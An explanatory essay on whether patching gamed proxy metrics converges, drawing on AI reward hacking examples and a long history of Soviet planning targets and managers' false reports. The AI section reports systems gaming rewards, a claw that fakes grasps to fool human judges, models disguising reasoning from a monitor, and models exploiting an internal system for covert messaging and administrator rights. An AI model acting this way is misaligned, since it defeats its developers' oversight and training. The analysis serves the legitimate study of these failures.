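# Does repeatedly patching a gamed training metric converge, or does the gaming move elsewhere?

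## What does it mean to patch a gamed metric, and what would count as convergence?

People who set goals for others usually cannot fully measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure instead. Soviet planners wanted useful goods but set factories targets in tonnes. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes, among other examples, a government that wants less crime and tracks the number of reported crimes. The goal itself is called the true objective, and the measured quantity that earns the reward is called the proxy. AI developers routinely use proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, small automatic checks that stand in for working code.

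Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It goes back to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects cases from education, war, ecology and neuroscience, and presents a more cautious version in which rewarding a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but whether and how far the two diverge depends on what else in the system counters that pressure.

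In AI the pressure comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Over many repetitions the system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in different situations. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a program that runs tests, a person who compares two answers, or a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's past judgements to predict how they would score something new. The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the true objective affects training only as far as the grader captures it.

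The standard example of a gamed metric comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play it, using the game's own score as the reward and assuming that a high score meant a good race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

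Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. AI researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An exploit is one way of doing this, such as circling in the lagoon. Gaming does not require bad intent, as with the boat agent, which had no concept that anyone wanted a race.

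### The patch loop

A developer who sees the boat going in circles will usually change something and train again. That change is a patch, and the procedure as a whole runs like this:

1. The developer chooses a proxy and rewards it.
2. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest.
3. Somebody notices that the score comes from an exploit.
4. The developer patches the proxy, its checks or its penalties so that the exploit no longer pays.
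5. Training resumes under the new rules, and the loop goes back to step 3.

One way to patch a gamed metric is to add missing conditions to the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. If the grader is a reward model, the patch may be more human feedback on the gaming behaviour. Sometimes developers leave the reward unchanged and fix the simulator or test environment.

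Step 5 matters because a strong exploit hides weaker ones. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents at the games company Electronic Arts to score against the computer-controlled goalie in an ice hockey game. Twenty separate runs with the ordinary reward all ended in one of two shots. The team then patched the reward by withdrawing it from any shot that resembled one an earlier agent had found (same type of shot, taken from within two metres), and trained a fresh agent after each patch. Two series of such runs found both of the original shots and eight more strategies, so a handful of runs after a patch revealed more about the goalie's weaknesses than twenty runs without one. Some of the strategies may be fair play, but when the developers reviewed the method's first results, six matched exploits that human testers had found by hand.

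### Where the loop can lead

Patching has converged when further optimization against the patched metric produces no new exploits and the system serves the true objective. The second condition is needed because a system that has stopped finding exploits may also have stopped doing anything useful. Sometimes a single patch appears to be enough. A programmer named Whidden rewarded an agent in the game Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before, to encourage exploration. The agent stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went off to explore the rest of the map.

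Relocation means that gaming reappears in another form or on another dimension after a patch. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, because the playing field had no edge. The researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then developed much of the inventive play the researchers had hoped for, but they also found new ways to exploit the simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes to get over the hiders' defences, and hiders pushed ramps out through the walls so seekers couldn't use them.

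There is an argument for expecting the gaming to move elsewhere. *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when a search for high-scoring behaviour runs into a ban, it will often settle on the most similar behaviour that the ban does not cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that this neighbouring behaviour may be just as dangerous. The argument applies only if the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours and the designer lacks an exact criterion of success. Noughts and crosses is not rich enough, because if the centre square is forbidden, anyone can check that no other square works almost like it. Chess is far richer, but it has an exact definition of a win, so the designers of a chess program do not need an endless series of patches to specify which final positions are good. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about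 patching is over how much of AI training has a similarly exact criterion of success.

Gaming is concealed when it moves to a place where the overseer does not see it. Researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp objects, with people judging success from video. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers noticed and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Christiano expects such corrections to work "for a while", until the systems become too complex for people to work out what needs correcting. A patch can also make concealment more likely. Rogero warns that when developers build a monitor of a model's written reasoning into the training signal, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning and keep gaming.

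A last possibility is cycling, in which the overseer drops a patch and returns to an earlier proxy, usually because the patch causes problems of its own. John and colleagues mention Princeton University, which tried to halt grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and Princeton eventually dropped the policy. They call the wider pattern of hacking and counter-hacking the "proxy treadmill" and expect it to produce ever more elaborate rules. Elaborate rules are compatible with progress, since they can accumulate from patches that did close exploits.

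### An example with three exploits

Suppose an AI system can do a job honestly, which scores 6 on the proxy, or use exploit A, B or C, which score 10, 8 and 7. Only honest work serves the true objective. Suppose also, generously, that training always ends on the highest-scoring behaviour, and that a patch reduces its exploit's score to zero and affects nothing else. After each round, the overseer patches the exploit if they notice it. The table shows where training ends in each round.

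| Round | Every patch works fully | First patch bans only the visible form of A | Overseer cannot see C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10) | A (10) | A (10) |
| 2 | B (8) | variant of A (9) | B (8) |
| 3 | C (7) | B (8) | C (7), patching stops |
| 4 | honest work (6) | C (7) | C (7) |

If each patch works fully, three patches are enough to produce honest work. The score falls in every round, from 10 at the start to 6 at the end, while all of the improvement in the true objective comes from the last patch. A developer who judged the patches by the score would conclude that each one had made the system worse.

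Now suppose the first patch bans only the visible form of A, so that a variant worth 9 survives. The same three patches now end at C, and a fourth would still reach honest work if A has only one variant. But if each further ban on A's wording lowers the next variant's value by just a tenth of a point, the developer must remove thirty variants, worth from 9 down to 6.1. Something similar happened in the simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), where many patches addressed the wording of a loophole but left its mechanism intact. Most of the simulated environments reached their best scores early, but the number of loopholes found kept rising through all 100 rounds, so a score that has levelled off is poor evidence of convergence.

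In the last column the patches work fully again, but the overseer cannot see C. Patching stops after the second patch, and the record shows two exploits found and both closed, so it looks as clean as the record of the successful case. The final score is higher, 7 compared with 6, but the overseer cannot tell from this that anything is wrong, because it does not know in advance what honest work would score.

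A policy that stops changing after a repair can still be gaming the metric. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this kind of stability as a formal stopping test and proves that such a policy performs at least as well as a chosen reference policy. But the proof assumes, among other things, that the feedback ranks behaviours by the true objective. An overseer who mistakes C for honest work breaks that assumption.

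Even when training settles on honest work, as in the first column, it stays there only while conditions are fixed. An exploit D worth 5 would do no harm there, because honest work scores higher. But if the tasks became harder and honest work scored only 4, training would move to D. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder variants. A stronger optimiser may also find an exploit worth 9 that earlier ones could not reach. And if the developer drops the patch on A because the check is expensive to run, training returns to A.

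### What could show convergence

An absence of reported gaming cannot by itself show convergence, because the system may have stopped gaming or its overseer may have stopped detecting it. Rogero describes a case from 2026 in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator rights. The company learned of this only when the system crashed, so for those two months it had no such gaming to report. It revoked the rights, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training, and within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

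The most direct remedy is an independent measure of the true objective. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent scored well, partly by moving in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from launching fireballs. The trick depended on errors in the imitation, so testing the agent in the real game would expose it, whatever the training score. Few developers have such a direct test. Independent measures are usually slow or expensive, which is why developers adopt a proxy. A measure also stays independent only while nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between models.

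Developers can test for convergence by measuring how often new exploits turn up as optimisation continues. Retesting the old exploit is not enough. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, the original exploits almost never worked after a patch, but a fresh attack showed that some benchmarks were still highly vulnerable. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an automated adversary attacked each grading rubric again after its first patch and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Further repairs cut the exploits' average lead over honest answers from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalised scale, but the honest answer scored higher on only a third of the tasks, so the small average lead is not enough to show convergence. A low rate of new exploits may also mean only that the attacker is weak, and the count omits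 any exploit that the attacker's own grader cannot recognise.

Indicators that nobody rewards can reveal some of the gaming that a rewarded metric misses. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, they paid for tails instead, and residents delivered thousands. The official count suggested that the campaign was going well. But people began to see live rats without tails in the city, presumably because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents had started to farm rats. Catchers had no reason to hide the tailless rats because no money depended on them, but a fine for each one seen in the street would have given them a reason.

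## How did Soviet managers respond to targets in weight, size and gross value?

Soviet industry rewarded managers for meeting metrics for much longer than the rat bounty in Hanoi lasted. From about 1930, every state factory worked to an annual plan that had the force of law, and its managers' pay and prospects depended on fulfilling it. Superiors judged an enterprise by plan figures known as success indicators. Until the 1965 reform, the most important was gross output, the total value of what an enterprise produced, including the materials it bought from others. Many industries also had targets in physical units such as tonnes or square metres.

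### How a plan reached a factory

The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, set the priorities. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned them into output targets for ministries and regions, which divided the targets among their factories, farms and building organisations. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) describes this process in the 1970s. Gosplan set figures in physical units for goods that made up about 80 percent of the value of industrial production. Enterprises then bargained with their superiors over how much they would produce and what materials they would receive. Gosplan also compared the planned supply of each good with its planned uses. If steel ran short, Gosplan could raise the steel target, but the mills then needed more coal, which upset the balance for coal. Planners probably followed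 only the first few of these effects.

Planners could not list every product in every size, so they set totals, such as tonnes of rolled steel or roubles of furniture. These totals left producers much of the choice of which types to make. Customers wanted particular types but had little say, because goods were scarce and they could seldom buy elsewhere.

Each enterprise reported its own results to the ministry above it or, from 1957, to a regional economic council. Local party and government officials also supervised it. These superiors all had to show that plans were going smoothly at the enterprises below them, so the people who judged whether an enterprise had met its plan also had an interest in good reports.

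### What managers stood to gain or lose

The reward for fulfilling a plan had a sharp threshold. A director whose factory missed its monthly output target by a single percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) cites these figures from the economist Joseph Berliner, whose 1957 book on Soviet managers drew on interviews with emigrants.

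Bonuses were at first much smaller when averaged over all managerial and professional staff. Granick (1978), in *Economic Innovation and Economic Management*, puts them at 4 percent of earnings in heavy industry in autumn 1934 and 11 percent in 1940. He concludes that careers mattered more than bonuses in the 1930s. In the branches of heavy industry for which he has figures, between 25 and 34 percent of directors in 1934 and 1936 had held their post for less than a year. Of the heavy-industry directors who changed jobs between January 1934 and March 1937 and whose next post he could trace, 39 percent moved to a lower post.

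Superiors used their own judgement in these career decisions. They gave great weight to gross output, but they could also reward a director for getting a new machine into production. Granick believes this discretion was the chief reason Soviet industry absorbed new designs much better in the 1930s than later. But the country was also importing foreign equipment and building many new plants in that decade, so his explanation is plausible but unproven.

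The purges had put a generation of young managers into office, and after 1940 they stayed there. By 1962 most directors of Leningrad's leading enterprises had apparently held their posts for more than fifteen years. Demotion for failure became rare, as did promotion. Bonuses rose during the war to two or three times their 1940 share of earnings. That share later fell, but in the early 1960s it was still double that of 1934.

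Workers' pay also gave directors a reason to favor gross output. The money a factory could spend on wages depended largely on its gross output per worker, and by the late 1940s the State Bank had become much stricter about overspending. A director who neglected gross output could not pay enough to attract and keep good workers, and directors now stayed in their jobs long enough to suffer the consequences.

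Granick concludes that between 1940 and 1965 a manager's expected lifetime earnings came to depend almost entirely on fulfilling the gross output plan. His model assumes that managers care only about money, which he calls unrealistic. The history is still instructive for studying patching, because the formal rules had hardly changed since the 1930s, yet pressure on the proxy grew as other influences on managers fell away.

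### What each unit rewarded

On 29 June 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, complained to the Central Committee about how planners measured output. The text appeared in Zaria Vostoka (1959), a party newspaper in Soviet Georgia. Chandelier factories, he said, received credit for every tonne, so they made their chandeliers heavy and used copper where iron or wood would have done. Planners also set targets by weight for many engineering products, so machine frames weighed twice as much as necessary.

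Furniture factories had plans set in roubles, so a massive armchair counted for more than a plain chair, and a factory that made plain chairs had to make many more of them to fulfil its plan. Khrushchev said that everybody understood this and talked about it, but factories kept favouring the armchairs. Earlier in the same speech, he reported with approval that industry had fulfilled its five-month plan for gross output by 105 percent.

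A target in tonnes can also distort the mix of products without making any single product heavier. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) quotes a 1955 report by the premier, Nikolai Bulganin. In 1954, the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy had exceeded its plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tonnes but had fallen short by 155,000 tonnes on special steel sections, 85,000 on rolled wire and 25,000 on rolled wheels. It must therefore have produced about 438,000 tonnes more of other kinds of metal than planned. The special sections were in short supply, so the extra metal was a poor substitute.

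Planners had given the ministry separate quotas for these categories to make the total more meaningful. In AI training terms, the quotas were a patch on the tonnage target. They failed because the penalty for missing them was smaller than the penalty for missing the total. Bulganin found the same pattern in three machinery ministries, each of which had exceeded its overall plan but missed the plan for important types of equipment.

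Targets by weight also gave factories a reason to refuse lighter materials. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* reports that the chemical industry wanted plastic pipe to replace cast iron, which corroded, but no factory would make it because pipe quotas were set in tonnes and plastic weighs less. The report dates from after 1965, so targets by weight were evidently still in use after that year's reform.

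For area, Western accounts usually give the example of window glass, where a plan in square metres favours thin panes that break easily and a plan in tonnes favours thick ones. Housing is a better documented case. The seven-year plan that began in 1959 promised some 650 million square metres of urban housing. Harrison describes a party investigation in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, where builders completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks, with 50,000 square metres of space, that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roof. The city's executive had shared out a bonus of a million roubles for the previous year's construction plan, which the city had also failed to complete properly.

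Transport organisations had targets in tonne-kilometres, the weight of the freight multiplied by the distance it travels. A lorry that carries 5 tonnes for 200 kilometres scores 1,000, ten times as much as one that carries the same load for 20 kilometres. The unit rewarded heavy loads and long hauls, whether or not anyone needed them. Depots could also report journeys that never took place. Harrison found one that invented journeys for its drivers in 1949 and 1950.

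Gross value targets avoid the crudest effects of weight and size targets, but they reward expensive inputs. Suppose a factory buys cloth for 60 roubles, does 40 roubles' worth of work on it, and reports a coat worth 100. If it switches to cloth that costs 110 roubles, it can report 150, although its own contribution is still 40. A manager whose target was in roubles therefore gained nothing by using cheaper materials, and could lose the bonus by doing so.

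The same arithmetic inflated the national figures. As the CIA paper explains, coking coal is counted once in the coal industry's output, again in the value of the steel, and a third time if another factory uses that steel. Growth rates are still roughly right if the degree of double counting stays constant. But if factories pass more half-finished goods to one another, recorded output rises even when the country has no more finished goods than before.

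Some factories kept making old products for too long because switching to new ones would have interrupted production. Khrushchev's example was a machine-tool factory in Saratov that went on making an obsolete gear-cutting machine, although designers had produced models in 1955 that were 50 percent more productive. The regional council paid the factory's staff several hundred thousand roubles for exceeding the plan, including 21,000 to the director. Any target for current volume, whatever its unit, discourages factories from switching products.

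### Many units at once

In popular accounts, Soviet planners set a target by number and got tiny goods, then changed to weight and got huge ones, so each correction produced the opposite fault. The earliest known source for the best-known account, about a nail factory, is a 1954 cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. In the cartoon, a factory has met its entire plan with one gigantic nail. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager replies that it doesn't matter, because they have fulfilled the plan. The cartoon may exaggerate something that happened, but it is not evidence of a particular factory or of a change from one unit to another. In 1957 *Newsweek* told the two-stage version as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, but gave neither a date nor a Soviet source.

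The documented cases do not form such a sequence. In the summer of 1959, chandeliers and machine frames had targets in tonnes, furniture in roubles and housing in square metres. Harrison notes that plans for industry, construction and transport were usually in roubles at fixed prices, while the state bought food and timber by weight or volume. One enterprise could have several of these targets at once, and gross output counted most.

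This limits what the years before 1965 can show about repeated patching. The armchair and chandelier examples show that different proxies encourage different exploits, but not that furniture makers had made light chairs under an earlier target and then switched to heavy ones. Showing that would require comparing the same industry before and after a correction, and such comparisons are rare in this period. The closest cases are the category quotas for steel and the penalties for false reports.

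### False reports and hidden capacity

Managers who could not fulfil the plan could still report that they had. The Russian word for this fictitious output is *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The simplest method was to borrow from the following month. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, which it did not complete until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44 percent short of that month's plan, but on 2 October it reported fulfilling 100.3 percent of it. Regional party officials knew, and encouraged the director to catch up quietly. The scheme probably failed because the factory won a prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble.

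Buyers noticed missing deliveries at once, so a larger fraud usually needed their help. In the countryside, some state buyers issued receipts for goods they never received. Only one affair became a national scandal. In 1958 Khrushchev decided to match American meat consumption per head, which would have required deliveries to rise from 8 to more than 20 million tonnes by 1965. The province of Riazan made spectacular promises, and other regions copied them. Officials had huge numbers of farm animals slaughtered, counted the same deliveries again as they moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as already made. The scandal broke in January 1961, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

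The drop in trials after an earlier crackdown was a poor guide to whether the gaming had ended. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered courts to treat false plan reports as a serious crime, and 160 trials followed between October and the next June. New cases then almost stopped, and the justice minister of the Russian republic asked permission to end his monthly reports because he had so little to put in them. But Harrison also examined the files of the party's own investigators, who substantiated 88 cases for the years 1943 to 1962. The number of cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and again in 1960.

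Harrison argues that more cases in a year reflected more fraud, not just harder investigation. The argument is that a crackdown should bring in pettier offences and so lower the average loss, but in the party files the average loss was higher in years with more cases. The party's control commission also admitted that it had neglected warnings about the wave of fraud around 1960.

Managers also misreported in the opposite direction, by hiding what their factories could do. The Marxist writer Tony Cliff quotes a Soviet press report about a brick plant that cut its baking cycle to 9.8 hours in 1954, when the industry average was 12.4. Its superiors set the 1955 plan at 9.7 hours. Raw materials then ran short, and the plant missed its plan for the first quarter. It was listed as a laggard even though it produced more from its equipment than other plants that had met their plans. A manager who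 saw this had good reason to understate capacity and ask for a low target.

Spare capacity also protected managers against late deliveries and sudden increases in the plan. Harrison's cases include a textile factory that met its plan with equipment it wasn't supposed to have, and a cotton farm that reported high yields because it had left some of its land out of the figures. It is harder to establish how far managers held back output to keep future targets low, which economists call the ratchet effect. Granick thinks the effect probably became important after 1940. But the Soviet complaints concerned individual enterprises, for which he had no statistics, and the figures for whole ministries in the early 1950s do not show it.

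### How much the evidence can bear

Most of the colourful examples come from Soviet newspapers and speeches. Censors checked the press and allowed criticism that suited current policy. Alec Nove, a British economist who studied Soviet planning, warned in 1956 that a collection of such complaints gives a comforting but false picture (quoted by Nutter and colleagues). A burst of criticism could mean that an industry was especially bad, that the authorities had begun a campaign to improve it, or that they wanted to discredit a minister. Nove added that Western firms could keep their inefficiencies private. Nutter and colleagues accept most of this but think the warning goes too far, because Soviet industry did favour quantity over quality and variety.

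Bad goods alone are weak evidence of gaming, because Soviet factories made them before they had compulsory annual plans. In the 1920s, a government commission found that galoshes lasted half as long as in 1913 and that matchboxes were 15 percent short. Untrained workers, poor materials and customers with no alternative can explain much of this, and all three persisted under planning. The stronger evidence is a fault that matches the unit of the target, such as excess weight where the plan was in tonnes or excess cost where it was in roubles. Khrushchev's speech shows that the practice was familiar enough for him to complain about it, but he did not say how many factories made heavy chandeliers.

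Emigrants could describe practices that the press left out, but most had held junior posts and knew of many events only second-hand. They generally agreed that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. Harrison found large ones in the archives. Where the files give enough detail, the average fraud covered 25 percent of the plan in the court cases and 22 percent in the party investigations. But these files probably over-represent serious cases, because officials chose which trials to summarise and which complaints to pursue. The files prove that large frauds occurred and could last for months, but the emigrants may still have been right that most were small. Nobody has a figure for the share of enterprises that falsified reports or chose products to suit the unit their target was measured in.

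Output of many goods did grow a great deal. Steel production rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 45.2 million in 1955, according to the Soviet figures in Time's *Great Expectations*. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, estimates that output per head rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1929 to a little over a third in 1964, despite collectivisation and the German invasion. He uses Western estimates because the official statistics came from the same reports that determined managers' rewards. From 1950 to 1987, national income grew 10.8-fold in the official series and 5.8-fold in the CIA's. The two series define income somewhat differently, but Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who distrusted the official figures and made his own estimates, found the same average growth rate as the CIA, 3.8 percent a year.

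## What changed when planners replaced gross output with sales, profit and net output?

From 1965, planners changed the success indicators for the same factories several times, so we can compare what managers did before and after a patch. Kushnirsky gives a detailed account in *Soviet Planning*. He spent almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine, moved to the United States in 1979 and wrote the account two years later. He had read some of the memos in which Gosplan's specialists complained about the indicators. But he writes about the planners, and rarely says how many factories behaved in a particular way.

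### Sales and profit

In September 1965 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, presented a reform to the party's Central Committee. In his speech, *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965), he complained that gross output gave factories credit for poor goods that went unsold. He proposed to count only what a factory sold, so that a factory that struggled to sell bad goods would miss its plan. The change also addressed an accounting trick. Gross output included unfinished goods, and according to Kushnirsky, managers understated their stock of these when drawing up the plan and overstated it when reporting results.

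Kosygin added targets for total profit and for profitability, the profit per rouble of capital. He argued that profit reflected costs, quantity, variety and quality together. Each factory would pay part of its profit into a bonus fund. The fund's size would depend on the growth of sales or profit and on profitability, provided the factory also made the required mix of key products. Evsei Liberman, a professor in Kharkov, had opened the public debate on profit with a 1962 article in *Pravda*. He explained in *Economic Methods and the Effectiveness of Production* (1965) that the sales target was supposed to place production "under the economic control of purchasers".

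The reformers cut other targets to give managers more freedom. Factories had received four labour targets, for productivity, staff numbers, average wages and the total wage fund. The reformers kept only the wage fund target. Kosygin thought it was too early to drop it, because people would then have more money than there were goods to buy. Production cost was also no longer a compulsory target.

Customers never gained the control that Liberman expected. Goods were as scarce as before, so a supplier could punish a complaint about one delivery by delaying the next, which put the customer's plan at risk. Kushnirsky says that customers therefore accepted whatever terms suited the supplier. He gives the example of a shoe factory whose poor boots the trade organisation accepts because they are better than none. The factory has made a sale, but the boots sit unsold in shops for years instead of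 in its warehouse.

Sales targets rewarded expensive inputs, just as gross value targets had. Kushnirsky reports that managers began to concentrate on goods that used a lot of material and energy or contained many finished parts from other factories. This was especially easy for machine builders, who could exceed the plan in roubles while making fewer machines than planned.

Rising prices also helped factories meet their sales targets. Between 1975 and 1980 the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5 percent, that of trucks by 43.7 percent and that of forges and presses by 28.7 percent. Planners deliberately assumed smaller increases, hoping to restrain prices, so factories could exceed a sales target without producing more. The sales indicator did not necessarily cause these increases, since costs were rising and some of the machines were better. Kushnirsky's team tried to separate better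 technology from higher prices in the machine-building figures but could not, because the statistics treated improved goods as completely new products.

National figures show a similar gap between value and quantity. In 1977, according to the CIA, industrial output grew by 5.7 percent in value, slightly more than planned, and all but two industrial ministries fulfilled their plans. Yet more than two thirds of the individual products with published figures missed their targets. Higher prices or a shift to more expensive goods could produce this result, although some of the missed targets may have been too ambitious.

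In electricity and gas, the new sales target rewarded waste. Suppliers pressed other enterprises to take as much energy as possible, especially near the end of a year when the suppliers were about to miss their target. Customers had little reason to refuse, because the state covered their costs. Planners tolerated this until the world energy crisis, and in 1974–75 they abolished the sales target for both industries.

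### Two incentives that cancelled out

The 1965 reform also included a patch to discourage managers from asking for low targets, which they had done because factories earned large bonuses for exceeding the plan. Under the new rules, output within the plan earned a higher rate than output above it. For example, at rates of 10 and 6 roubles a unit, a factory that can usually make 110 units would earn 1,100 roubles with a plan of 110 and 1,020 with a plan of 90. The reformers expected managers to choose the higher plan.

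Kushnirsky says that managers asked for even lower targets than before. Missing the plan still brought penalties, and in this example a manager could give up 80 roubles to get a margin of 20 units against late supplies or broken machines. A low target also left room for a large surplus, which made up for the lower rate.

A charge on capital failed for a different reason. Factories had treated machines and buildings as free, so the reformers made them pay for these out of profit. But after a profitable factory had paid the charge and filled its bonus fund, it had to hand most of the remaining profit to the state. Suppose a factory earns 100 roubles, pays a charge of 10, keeps 10 and hands over 80. If the charge rises to 15, it hands over 75 and still keeps 10. The charge could hurt only unprofitable factories, and these received help from the state budget.

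### The old targets return

Under the sales target, a factory's bonus fund grew with its sales even if it spent more on materials, or more on wages within its fixed total. Labour productivity suffered and costs rose. In 1973 planners therefore brought back compulsory targets for productivity growth, which the 1965 reform had abolished.

Productivity is output divided by the number of employees, so a target for it does not by itself limit employment. A factory that exceeded its output plan could hire more people and still reach the required ratio. Planners added direct limits on staff for factories in Moscow and Leningrad, but some important enterprises got the Central Committee's permission to bring in workers from elsewhere. In the official figures that Kushnirsky gives, labour productivity grew by 25 percent in 1971–75 and by 17 percent in 1976–80. Restoring the target did not stop the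 slowdown, though shortages of raw materials and other problems could have outweighed any benefit.

The specialists' memos also recommended a return to cost targets. Their superiors refused, because new and better products often cost more to make and the government had declared 1971–75 a period of quality. Instead, they tightened the norms for how much material and energy each product could use. Gosplan often based these norms on actual use in the previous year, minus a compulsory reduction. This extended the ratchet effect to materials, and Kushnirsky says factories kept their norms loose enough to be cut later.

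Planners could not apply material norms without knowing how many units of each product the country would make, so they began to set targets for more products in physical units again. The central plan covered about 4,000 products in 1963–64, about 2,700 in 1968–70, and about 4,000 again in 1981. In AI training, this would be called cycling. Planners had removed detailed controls because these stifled initiative, and restored them because the broader indicators left too much room for gaming.

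They also added more terms to the bonus formula. Kushnirsky quotes a simplified version by the economist Joseph Berliner:

B = B₀ + W₀ [k₁(V − V₀) + k₂(P − P₀) + k₃(L − L₀)]

B is the planned bonus fund for the year, and B₀ is the amount already approved in the five-year plan. W₀ is the wage bill in the last year before that plan began. V, P and L are the year's targets for output growth, profitability and productivity growth, and V₀, P₀ and L₀ are the five-year plan's targets for the same year. The coefficients k₁, k₂ and k₃ weight the differences between the two sets of targets. The formula rewarded factories for accepting annual targets above those in the five-year plan. But because its terms are added together, a factory could offset a low target on one indicator with a high target on another.

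From 1976 planners also set targets for the share of products in the highest official quality category. At the Ministry of Instrument Building that share rose from 8.5 percent in 1975 to 24.9 percent in 1978, according to an article by S. Osadchenko translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Economic Affairs* (1980), a United States government publication. The share alone is not enough to tell whether the ministry's products improved or the ministry became better at getting them certified.

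### Penalties for missed deliveries

Even with all these indicators, a factory could reach its sales target by delivering too much of one product and too little of another. In 1976–77 planners devised a bonus calculation that stopped the surplus from hiding the shortfall. If Q is planned sales, S the value of deliveries above contract and U the value of missing deliveries, actual sales are Q + S − U, but planners counted only Q − U. A factory with a plan of 1,000 roubles, a surplus of 70 and a shortfall of 50 had sold 1,020 roubles' worth of goods, but planners credited it with 950.

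This was a direct patch on a known exploit, and it reduced bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979. Yet Kushnirsky reports little effect on deliveries. Superiors kept changing plans and product ranges during the year, and prices also changed, so planners found it hard to tell which shortfalls were the supplier's fault. Managers could also make up for lost bonuses through about thirty special bonus funds for various achievements.

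### Normative net output

A decree of July 1979 tackled the reward for expensive materials by leaving materials out of the score. Net output is the value that a factory adds to what it buys. Many factories could not calculate it for individual products, because they did not know how to divide general costs among them. Planners therefore gave each product a fixed norm, and a factory multiplied the norm by the number of units it made. Kushnirsky gives the formula for the norm:

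N = W(1 + K) + normative profit

W is the wages of the production workers who make the product. K is the ratio of the pay of managers and other staff to the pay of production workers, so a K of 0.25 adds 25 kopecks for every rouble of W. Normative profit is the profit planners considered normal, whatever the factory actually earned, and is a standard percentage of the product's cost without materials. The norm they finally approved was usually somewhat below N.

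Suppose a factory can make product A or product B, and a unit of either takes the same machine time. The invented figures below are based on a K of 0.25, a normative profit of 25 percent, and no costs other than pay and materials.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 60 |
| Materials | 75 | 15 |
| Pay of production workers (W) | 16 | 28.8 |
| Pay of other staff (W × K) | 4 | 7.2 |
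| Normative profit | 5 | 9 |
| Net output norm (N) | 25 | 45 |

A sales target favours A, by 100 to 60, while a net output target favours B, by 45 to 25. A factory that switched all its machines from A to B would see its sales fall by 40 percent and its net output rise by 80 percent. Neither indicator measures which product buyers need. If they need A, the 1979 patch has removed the reward for using expensive materials but given the factory a reason to make B instead.

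A factory could not raise its score by putting more workers on the same product, because the norm for that product was fixed. To raise its score, it had to choose products with higher norms or persuade planners to set the norms higher.

B's advantage also depends on having spare workers, since B needs 80 percent more labour for the same machine time. If labour is the limiting factor, the factory earns about 1.56 roubles of net output per rouble of production wages on either product. The decree limited the number of employees at each enterprise, partly to stop factories from favouring labour-heavy work.

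### Prediction and observation

In 1981, Kushnirsky predicted that net output targets would push factories towards labour-heavy products, despite the limits on staff. He also expected managers to bargain for the highest staff limit they could get. They could then cut a few posts each year and report steady growth in productivity, which had become one of the main indicators for bonuses.

Some evidence for the first prediction already existed. The Ministry of Heavy Machine Building had used normative net output before the decree, and Osadchenko wrote in May 1980 that the indicator had given factories an interest in more labour-intensive output. But he did not say how far their product mix had changed. Under a safeguard he described, a factory that departed from its assigned products was supposed to replace them with others that needed a similar proportion of labour.

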